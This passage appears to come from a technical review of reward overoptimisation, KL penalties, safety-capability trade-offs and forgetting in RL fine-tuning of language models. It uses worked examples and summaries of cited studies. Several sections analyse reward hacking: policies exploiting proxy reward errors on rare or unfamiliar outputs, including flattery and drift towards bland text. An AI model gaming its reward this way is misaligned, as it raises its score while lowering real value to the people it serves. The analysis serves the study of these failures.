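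Statisticians call π* an exponentially tilted distribution, and physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the exponential factor in the formula cancels and π* equals π0. In theory, then, training with a safety reward doesn't change the model's behaviour on such prompts.

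### A worked example

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, 89% are useful and 1% are bland, and a classifier gives them rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1.0 respectively. The classifier scores bland text slightly higher than useful text because bland text contains nothing that could offend. But people would value a useful output at 1, a bland one at 0.2 and a toxic one at 0. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of β.

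| β | Toxic | Useful | Bland | Average proxy reward | Average value to people | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.3% | 94.5% | 1.2% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | almost 0 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.96 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.6 |

For β = 0.1, the three weights are 0.10 × 1, 0.89 × e⁹ and 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 0.1, 7,212 and 220. Dividing each by their sum gives the percentages in the table.

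Nearly all the safety gain comes in the first 0.12 nats of KL divergence from the initial model. Over the next 4.4 nats, optimisation removes about one toxic output in every 74,000 but replaces almost all the useful text with bland text. The proxy reward rises throughout, while the value to people peaks and then falls by four-fifths.

The order follows from the KL divergence each change requires. Removing outputs that make up a tenth of the distribution requires only −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, while moving all the probability onto outputs that make up a hundredth requires log 100, or 4.6 nats. The difference in reward between toxic and useful text is also nine times the difference between useful and bland text, so it takes effect at a much higher β. Bland text overtakes useful text only when β drops below about 0.022.

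Lowering β has a similar effect to training for longer. In an idealised form of policy-gradient training with no penalty, the policy passes through these same tilted distributions, and the equivalent value of 1/β grows in proportion to the number of steps. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping.

The classifier in the example overrates bland text by only 0.1 relative to useful text and ranks both far above toxic text, so it would do very well in an ordinary accuracy test.

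### Random noise gives diminishing returns

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss several versions of it, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, a response with proxy score s has an expected true reward of

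E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If X and Z both average zero and have equal variances, a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

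The fraction in the formula is always positive and does not depend on s, so the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy score. However, each additional nat of KL divergence adds less. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, tilting the policy to a divergence of K nats raises their average by √(2K) standard deviations. When X and Z each have a variance of one, the true reward rises by √K, so the gain is 1 at one nat, 2 at four nats and 3 at nine nats. More noise makes these gains smaller, but the true reward still rises with KL.

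Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that noise of this kind cannot explain the falling gold scores in their experiments. They think the noise accounts for some of the gap between proxy and gold scores that appears from the start.

The slope changes if the proxy's error is correlated with the true reward. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) replace the fraction with (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, c can be below −a, which makes the slope negative. This happens when the proxy strongly overrates bad responses. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the true reward falls by 0.25 for every point gained on the proxy.

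In that case, however, the true reward declines from the start. It can rise first and then fall only if the errors behave differently at high scores.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward errors that are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, as it does for financial returns. The paper proves that if a model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

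The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold t, raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, and scale down everything else to compensate. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of the outputs now score above t. The KL cost is about

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

which shrinks to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy.

For example, if the reward X has P(X > t) = t⁻³, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, raising the chance to one in 100,000 achieves the same gain with 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1% would require about 10 nats.

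A user of the first policy would get ordinary outputs 99% of the time. If the enormous rewards come from errors, true quality stays about where it started while the proxy reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the model may be no worse than before. It is a weak Goodhart effect as defined in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), because further optimisation is useless; in a strong Goodhart effect, further optimisation does harm.

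In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong kind, large errors tend to occur on poor outputs. As the required proxy score m increases, the expected true reward falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes the shape of the error's tail. Surprisingly, the reward falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter (a larger b).

The derivation of the optimal policy also fails under heavy tails, because the sum Z becomes infinite for every β. No best policy then exists, and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think trouble is likely when developers hold the KL divergence near a fixed target, as Faal and colleagues did. The policy could then gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and allowing the quality of its ordinary outputs to fall. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must find the policies in their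 proof.

The theory is much more favourable for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if these errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Rewards were roughly normally distributed when the smaller model scored 30,000 random token sequences and when the larger model scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The larger model's results on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found no way to raise the average reward substantially while staying close to the original language model. Using the best sequence in 1% of outputs would have increased the KL divergence from that model by 13 nats and the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered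 a tiny part of the space of possible texts, but the results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not the usual problem with such reward models.

An upper limit on the reward rules out failures that depend on a single text earning an enormous reward. A toxicity classifier's probability output has such a limit, since it never exceeds 1, but the raw output that Liu and colleagues used in their detoxification experiment does not. Even with a limit, the model can still become bland, as it does in the worked example, where every reward lies between 0 and 1.

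*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the squared relative change in each output's probability, averaged over the reference model's outputs. A policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The average reward can rise by at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Limiting this divergence therefore limits the rise in average reward even when the reward is heavy-tailed, provided that standard deviation is finite.

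### Proxies that fail on unfamiliar responses

Since the tested reward models looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on quality. Gao and colleagues have a similar explanation, which they call extremal Goodhart. Optimisation moves the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on, and the relationship between proxy and true reward weakens there. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the falling gold scores, and they see the slower decline with larger reward models as a sign that those models are more robust.

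An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how errors can do this even when they average zero at every level of quality. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, but has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre outputs in between. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. The average falls to 0.34 for those that score above 3, because nearly all of them are mediocre outputs with large positive errors. It rises slowly at still higher scores but stays below 1.

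Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a proxy that is accurate on typical outputs and wrong about rare ones. The base model produces good outputs with probability 1 − ε and bad ones with probability ε. The proxy gives each bad output a reward γ higher than a good one, although its true reward is 1 lower. In the notation used above, the optimal policy produces bad outputs with probability

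ε exp(γ/β) / (1 − ε + ε exp(γ/β))

If ε is 0.001 and γ is 0.5, a reviewer who checked 1,000 ordinary outputs would expect to find one scoring error. Yet the optimal policy would produce bad outputs 13% of the time at β = 0.1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.05.

Labelling more of the base model's outputs is an inefficient way to correct the proxy. Suppose the bad outputs come in 100 distinct forms and experts' labels correct the proxy only on outputs the experts have seen. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' bounds, if experts labelled 71,000 of the base model's outputs, there would still be a 95% probability that bad outputs made up more than 70% of the optimised policy at β = 0.05. About 1,500 labels would correct all 100 forms if the experts labelled outputs that optimisation is likely to favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues choose these outputs by starting from a model trained on the uncorrected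 proxy and giving extra weight to its less probable outputs. In their experiments on clinical notes and flattery, labelling the chosen outputs reduced exploitation of the proxy, while labelling the base model's outputs did not.

A proxy's errors can therefore lead to several kinds of curve, of which Khalaf and colleagues list four: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and immediate decline. They also present a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods, which would make the best stopping point easy to find. The theorem needs an extra condition, that average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. The example with mediocre outputs does not meet this condition, because quality rises, falls and then rises again.

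### How much improvement the preference data can support

These models take the proxy as given. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias instead study the maximum gain in true reward that a policy could achieve from a given amount of preference data.

Their model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the prompt or the rewards, and a KL budget of K nats. The average gain over the base policy is then at most

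σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum.

1. **The KL budget.** A general inequality states that moving from distribution Q to P can raise the average of any function f to at most KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]. The proof sets f to t times the reward's excess over its average. For normal rewards, this limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of that expression is σ√(2K).
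2. **The data.** M comparisons can mention at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can't do better than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of that many normally distributed rewards is, on average, at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

Suppose M is 100,000 and p is 0.01. The data then limit the gain to 3.9σ, and reaching that limit requires about 7.6 nats. With a KL budget of 4 nats, the limit is 2.8σ. With 20 nats, it is still 3.9σ, although the KL term alone would allow 6.3σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the data limit only to 4.45σ.

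Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy can come within a constant factor of this limit, even if the preference labels are noisy. The factor approaches √2 for large data sets. They advise increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Nobody knows p in practice, so the advice is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons could allow about 2.3 more nats. The numbers also don't transfer directly to PPO, because PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments to achieve the same improvement.

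The limit levels off as K grows but never falls, so the theorem does not predict a decline. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. Raising such a proxy's average raises the true reward's average by the same amount, so overoptimisation can't occur. The warning about larger budgets therefore relies on evidence that real reward models fall short of this ideal.

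To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The preference data covered up to 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the total number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. A 4-billion-parameter model then wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-n to these responses and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

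The theory predicts that this peak will grow in proportion to √log M. For the smallest proxy, a √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. It explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Results were similar when the researchers reweighted the same responses to imitate the tilted distribution, and somewhat weaker when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

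This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the advice on budgets only indirectly. None of these tests used reinforcement learning to train a policy.

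The model also suits general quality better than toxicity. Quality varies continuously, so a better response nearly always exists, whereas a response that is already harmless can't become much safer. If a fraction u of outputs is toxic, an ideal policy can remove them all with a KL divergence of −log(1 − u) from the initial policy, which is only 0.7 nats when half the outputs are toxic.

### Whether safety and ability must trade off

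Everything so far concerns errors in the reward. A separate theory proposes that safety and ability conflict even when the training targets are correct. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a model that has already had safety training and then learns a new task from examples. To preserve safety, the developer mixes in safety examples and minimises

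task loss + λ × safety loss

where each loss is the average negative log probability of the target responses. A larger λ gives more weight to safety. Let S(x) be the frequency of prompt x in the safety data, and let μ_s(x) and μ_f(x) be the target response distributions for safety and for the task. The main theorem limits how far the model's task loss can exceed the best possible:

excess task loss ≤ λ Σ S(x) KL(μ_s(x) ‖ μ_f(x))

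The sum covers only prompts that occur in both data sets. If these prompts make up 2% of the safety data, the targets differ by 3 nats on each prompt, and λ is 0.5, then the excess is at most 0.03 nats.

The theorem sets an upper limit on the loss of ability, so it can't prove that any loss must occur. It does show that there is no loss when the two data sets share no prompts, or when they have the same targets for the prompts they share. A conflict is unavoidable only where the targets for a shared prompt differ. If the target for a question about drug doses is an answer in one data set and a refusal in the other, and the two data sets have equal weight, the best compromise is to answer half the time.

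The proof of these conclusions assumes that a single set of parameters can match the task targets on task prompts and the safety targets on all other prompts. This amounts to assuming that learning one kind of response never interferes with another. Forgetting is that kind of interference, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how much forgetting safety training causes. The analysis also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it covers training on examples rather than reinforcement learning.

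Chen, Shen and colleagues also analyse a second approach, which keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of the safe model. The safety guarantee weakens as this distance increases. The guarantee for the new task doesn't depend on the distance, because the proof assumes the limit leaves room for a full gradient step. If the allowed distance is close to zero, the model can't learn the task, and this guarantee fails.

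A test of the theory used Llama-2-7B. Giving more weight to the "safety" data raised the loss on the task, and the effect was smallest when the task was editing code, which overlaps little with general instructions. But the "safety" data came from Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The experiment did not measure harmful responses or refusals, so it shows how two sets of instructions compete, and safety and ability may compete differently.

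*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) models the interference that the first theorem leaves out. It assumes that a skill depends on certain sensitive directions in parameter space and that the curvature of the loss steers training towards them. Movement in those directions grows with the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of that movement. Damage thus grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. The paper calls this loss "structurally inevitable", but only under its geometric conditions. It mainly studies fine-tuning that erodes safety, but its reasoning could also apply to an ability that safety training erodes if the same conditions held.

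Results from real models vary more than a mathematical law would suggest. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety by restricting changes to a model's parameters. On two Llama models, it improved safety and consistently lowered ability, as expected if the two trade off. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions, both safety and accuracy got worse.

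## Training length, overfitting and forgetting

Safety training often rewards only one thing, such as a low toxicity score, and longer training might weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Researchers can test this directly by training for different lengths of time and measuring those abilities after each. Few detoxification studies do this, and the clearest example doesn't use reinforcement learning.

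### A step sweep on steering maps

Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS, their method for adjusting a model's activations, for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps on the same 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. On Qwen-7B, 100 steps barely reduced toxicity, while 1,000 steps worked well. At 10,000 steps, the model's utility, measured by MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia, gradually declined, which they attribute to overfitting. They report the same problem at 30,000 steps with 1,024 sentences of each kind.

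This sweep is evidence about long optimisation on little data. It can't show how PPO would behave, because LinEAS trains steering maps without a reward and leaves the model's weights fixed.

Forgetting may also be a better name for the decline than overfitting. An overfitted method would get worse at reducing toxicity on new prompts, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues describe losses on tests unrelated to toxicity. Repetition is probably not the whole cause, and the number of steps seems to matter in its own right. If every step used 32 sentences of each kind, each sentence was used 1,000 times in 1,000 steps on the small set and about 940 times in 30,000 steps on the large set, yet only the longer run did noticeable harm.

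### Hints from the PPO search

For reinforcement learning, Rodríguez and colleagues only remark on how they tuned LRTC-RL, the PPO model they used as an upper-bound reference. They tried three learning rates and 10 to 20 passes through the prompts, and reused each batch of responses for up to 50 rounds of updates. A low learning rate with few passes underfitted, and a high rate with many passes tended to overfit. The paper gives no scores for the discarded runs, so it is unclear whether those models did badly on new prompts, on general tests or on both.

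The settings they kept for 32 sentences were mostly the gentlest in the search, with the lowest learning rate, the smallest adapter and only ten passes. They reused each batch for 20 rounds, so training took about 200 updates if each pass consisted of one batch of 32 prompts. LRTC-RL's small losses on MMLU therefore don't show what 10,000 updates would have done.

### How training on a few prompts can damage a model

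Suppose a developer uses PPO to train a model on 32 provocative prompts, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Damage could build up as follows:

1. Every update uses the same 32 prompts, so their quirks never average out as they would in a larger set.
2. After a while, nearly every response scores close to the maximum. The remaining differences mostly reflect noise in the classifier, such as a slight preference for one polite phrase over another.
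3. Many PPO implementations rescale advantages, as GRPO does, so these tiny differences keep pushing the model.
4. The model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that polishes its replies to the 32 prompts also shifts its answers to chemistry questions, and the reward contains nothing to reverse that shift.

The usual KL penalty gives only partial protection, because the training code computes it on the training prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on how much performance a model can lose on an old task, which depends on the KL divergence measured on the old task's data. A penalty computed on the new task's data prevents forgetting only if that data is similar enough to the old task's.

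How fast the model drifts depends on whether successive updates point in the same direction. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the KL divergence is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters. If the updates keep pointing the same way, Δ grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and KL grows with t². If they point in random directions, Δ grows with √t, and KL only with t. Gao and colleagues saw roughly quadratic growth in their PPO runs without a KL penalty, which suggests steady movement in one direction. With quadratic growth, a run that reached 5 nats after 1,000 steps would reach 20 after 2,000 and 80 after 4,000.

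GRPO may drift less. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between the number of GRPO steps and KL. One possible reason is that GRPO gets no signal from prompts the model has mastered when answers are scored only as right or wrong, whereas Gao and colleagues used a graded score.

In a path-finding experiment in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model trained without a KL penalty reached 100% accuracy on the training problems and stayed there. As training continued, it produced fewer and fewer different correct paths for each problem, until it produced only one. As this variety disappeared, further training lowered accuracy on the test problems. This was overfitting in the strict sense, and it was not visible in the training score. A KL penalty preserved the variety but limited training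 accuracy.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) used the fewest prompts possible, training on one problem at a time. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an earlier problem raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16. On a group of problems the model had already mastered, successes fell from 64 of 64 to 23. The average over the full test set fell only from 80.2 to 78.5, so it barely reflected the loss on that group.

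### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less than imitation

Despite these risks, reinforcement learning usually does less damage than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They produced dozens of models with different training settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty.

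As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on the other benchmarks stayed nearly the same. The more the supervised models improved on the new task, the further their scores on those benchmarks fell, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, which keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose a model gives answer A 30% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, both are correct, and all its other answers are wrong. Keeping only the correct responses gives a policy that answers A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its KL divergence from the original model is −log 0.4, or about 0.9 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Supervised training on a data set in which every answer is B would move the model 2.3 nats from the original and make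 it no more accurate than the first policy. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest policy that always earns the reward.

The theorem doesn't cover graded rewards, such as a toxicity classifier's raw score, and the same reasoning is much less reassuring for them. Every harmless response is equally good under a pass-or-fail reward, so a perfect policy may be close to the original model, but under a graded score only the highest-scoring response is perfect. If the original model gives that response a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, the nearest perfect policy is 40 nats away, and training without a penalty still favours moving towards it.

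Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation by lowering the probability of bad responses. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two more algorithms on the science questions. One trained the model only on its own correct responses, and the model forgot about as little as it did with GRPO. The other, SimPO, used good and bad responses that the model had not written, and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than the use of bad examples.

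In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss in performance on the others, which included two safety tests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Training task | Method | Gain on that task | Average loss on other tasks |
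|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Supervised | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| | GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. This supports the view that learning from the model's own responses matters more than the penalty. But every model was trained for only two passes through 10,000 or more prompts, so the results don't show what happens when a developer trains on a few dozen prompts for hundreds of passes. When PPO reuses each batch heavily, as in LRTC-RL, it learns partly from responses written by an older version of the model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study such algorithms.

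### The two directions of KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the result to the direction in which each method measures the distance between the model's policy π and a target policy π*. Supervised training minimises the forward divergence KL(π*‖π), which is large when the model rarely gives responses that the target gives. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence KL(π‖π*), which is large when the model gives responses that the target rarely gives. Reverse KL might seem more prone to forgetting, because it allows a model to drop whole types of good response.

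They tested this intuition in a simulation that represents old and new behaviour as two bell curves. When the policy was a single bell curve, reverse KL forgot slightly more. Once the policy had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new behaviour, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. When the policy had a separate curve for each behaviour, forward KL forgot more. It lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old behaviour, while reverse KL moved the second curve to the new behaviour and left the first largely intact.

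A language model has many distinct behaviours, so the second version is probably more realistic. Even in that version, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was further from the starting policy. This suggests that safety training is less risky when it slightly changes the model's tone than when it teaches a kind of response the model almost never gives.

The advantage may also depend on each method's training target. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the target for reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour, while plain supervised training fits only the new data. Mixing old examples into the supervised data also keeps the old behaviour from vanishing. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cautions that a comparison set up this way reflects the choice of targets as well as the direction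 of the divergence.

### How well drift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also propose that the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. If so, a developer could estimate the damage without testing every old ability. For the language models they tested, the relationship had an R² of 0.71, meaning that KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert reports comes from a toy experiment, in which a small image classifier learned to tell odd digits from even ones while the researchers tracked how well it still recognised clothing.

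The toy experiment provides good evidence that drift caused the forgetting there. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also tried to predict forgetting from how much the weights changed, but the best measure had an R² of only 0.58.

Other tests on language models give mixed results:

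- Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, so KL accounted for only about 27% of the variation. After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, a small Llama model had a KL of 1,255 and had lost 24 points on other tasks. After training on instructions, its KL was only 61, but it had lost 26 points.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set and often a negative one on another. Each correlation used only six measurements.
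- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* found no link between KL and lost accuracy under GRPO. Accuracy on the old task stayed stable in those runs, so there was little forgetting to predict.
- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looked at the loss of safety itself. Models that had received safety training with GRPO then learned to solve mathematics problems. The further they drifted, the lower their safety and helpfulness scores, though larger models lost less.

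KL is therefore more useful for warning of damage within one training set-up than for comparing damage across tasks. Changes inside the model may explain some of the damage that KL doesn't measure. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised training did, although the model learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning.

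### Very long runs

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers tested prolonged training on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using about 16,000 GPU-hours and roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following. Scores improved in all five areas, including by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

Validation scores fell towards the end of the run's first stage, and in the third stage the model started repeating its answers without stopping. The researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser, and one reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. Resets also allow the policy to drift further from the original model, because the KL penalty no longer refers to that model.

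The results show that long training can keep improving a model if the prompts are varied and someone monitors the training for problems. They provide little evidence about unrewarded abilities, because all five areas were part of the training. The researchers also decided when to intervene using parts of the benchmarks on which they reported the gains.

An improving average can hide many individual losses. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked the model's success rate on each test prompt during GRPO training. They split the change into two parts:

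net improvement = attained gain − unrecovered loss

Averaged over prompts, the attained gain is the rise from a prompt's initial success rate to its best so far, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from that best to its current rate. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics had an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, so its average success rate rose by only 10.7 points.

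The set of training prompts and the reward stayed the same throughout, but Shen and colleagues argue that the model changes its own training data as it learns, because its current abilities determine which responses it samples and which prompts give a training signal. To test this, they trained fresh copies of the starting models on the successful responses from GRPO runs, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. The difference was largest for a Llama model trained on coding, whose unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

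Some losses become permanent because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model no longer produces. Shen and colleagues tested this on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Ordinary GRPO largely stopped improving within 150 steps and ended at 31.8% accuracy, but accuracy reached 58.6% when they mixed earlier successes back into the training. In mathematics, ordinary GRPO collapsed at the two highest learning rates they tried, and a KL penalty did not reliably prevent it. The collapse fits Rodríguez and colleagues' remark about high learning rates, though the tasks and algorithms differ.

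*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) also describes models getting worse at prompts they had mastered earlier in the same run. The severity may depend on the model family. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), Llama and Gemma models often lost mastered skills as they improved on weaker ones, while Qwen models lost much less. Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments used only Qwen, so their results may understate how much reinforcement learning causes other families to forget. Chen, Razin and colleagues also found little forgetting in Llama models, but their training runs were short.

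### Telling overfitting from forgetting

Shen and colleagues' measurements on training prompts help to distinguish overfitting from other causes of loss. In coding, with only 320 training problems, unrecovered loss was small on the training problems but between 6 and 9 points on the test problems, which suggests some overfitting, although average test accuracy still rose. In mathematics, with about 53,000 training problems, the models lost earlier successes on both training and test problems. Overfitting can't explain the losses on the training problems.

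Neither result concerns abilities that were not rewarded. The best evidence on those abilities comes from the unrelated benchmarks in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, which show little forgetting under reinforcement learning with reliable right-or-wrong rewards. The remark about LRTC-RL is consistent with either overfitting or forgetting. Longer training is also not always harmful by itself. In the (N, K)-puzzle experiment, PPO with an exact reward kept improving on new problems.

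None of these studies varies both the number of steps and the number of prompts while training for safety. An experiment that did so could use PPO to detoxify a model with 32, 320 or 3,200 prompts, repeat each run with three random seeds, and save the model after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 updates. Two classifiers trained on unrelated data would score each saved model, but only the first would supply the reward. The table shows how each problem would appear as training continued if it occurred alone.

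| Measure | Overfitting | Overoptimisation | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on training prompts, first classifier | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Toxicity on new prompts, first classifier | Rises | Stays low | Stays low |
| Toxicity on training prompts, second classifier | Stays low | Rises | Stays low |
| Toxicity on new prompts, second classifier | Rises | Rises | Stays low |
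| Scores on unrelated benchmarks | Steady | Steady | Fall |

The design would also separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates. With 32 prompts per update, a model trained for 1,000 updates on 32 prompts sees each prompt as often as one trained for 10,000 updates on 320 prompts. If only the second model lost ability, the number of updates would be the more likely cause. If models trained on fewer prompts lost more ability after the same number of updates, the cause would be repetition. Another run with random rewards would show how much ability a model loses when the updates teach it nothing.

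Small losses would need careful measurement. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a score near 74% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and one run could not reliably show a half-point loss. The researchers would also have to count refusals among the wrong answers.

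## General benchmark scores before and after safety training

Most researchers measure lost ability with a simpler experiment, giving a model the same general tests before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method for reasoning models, defines the change as

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ0)

where J is the score on reasoning tests, θ0 stands for the model's parameters before safety training and θ for its parameters afterwards. A negative Δ is an alignment tax, or a safety tax in a reasoning model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. That wording assumes what the tests are meant to find out, and in some experiments Δ is zero or positive.

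### What the difference can show about cause

If safety training was the only change to the model between the two tests, any difference in score is due to that training or to chance. The difference does not show which part of the training was responsible. A developer may have trained the model on written refusals and then applied PPO, and either stage could have lowered the score. Separating their effects requires a test after each stage, and separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the data requires two runs with different algorithms on the same prompts.

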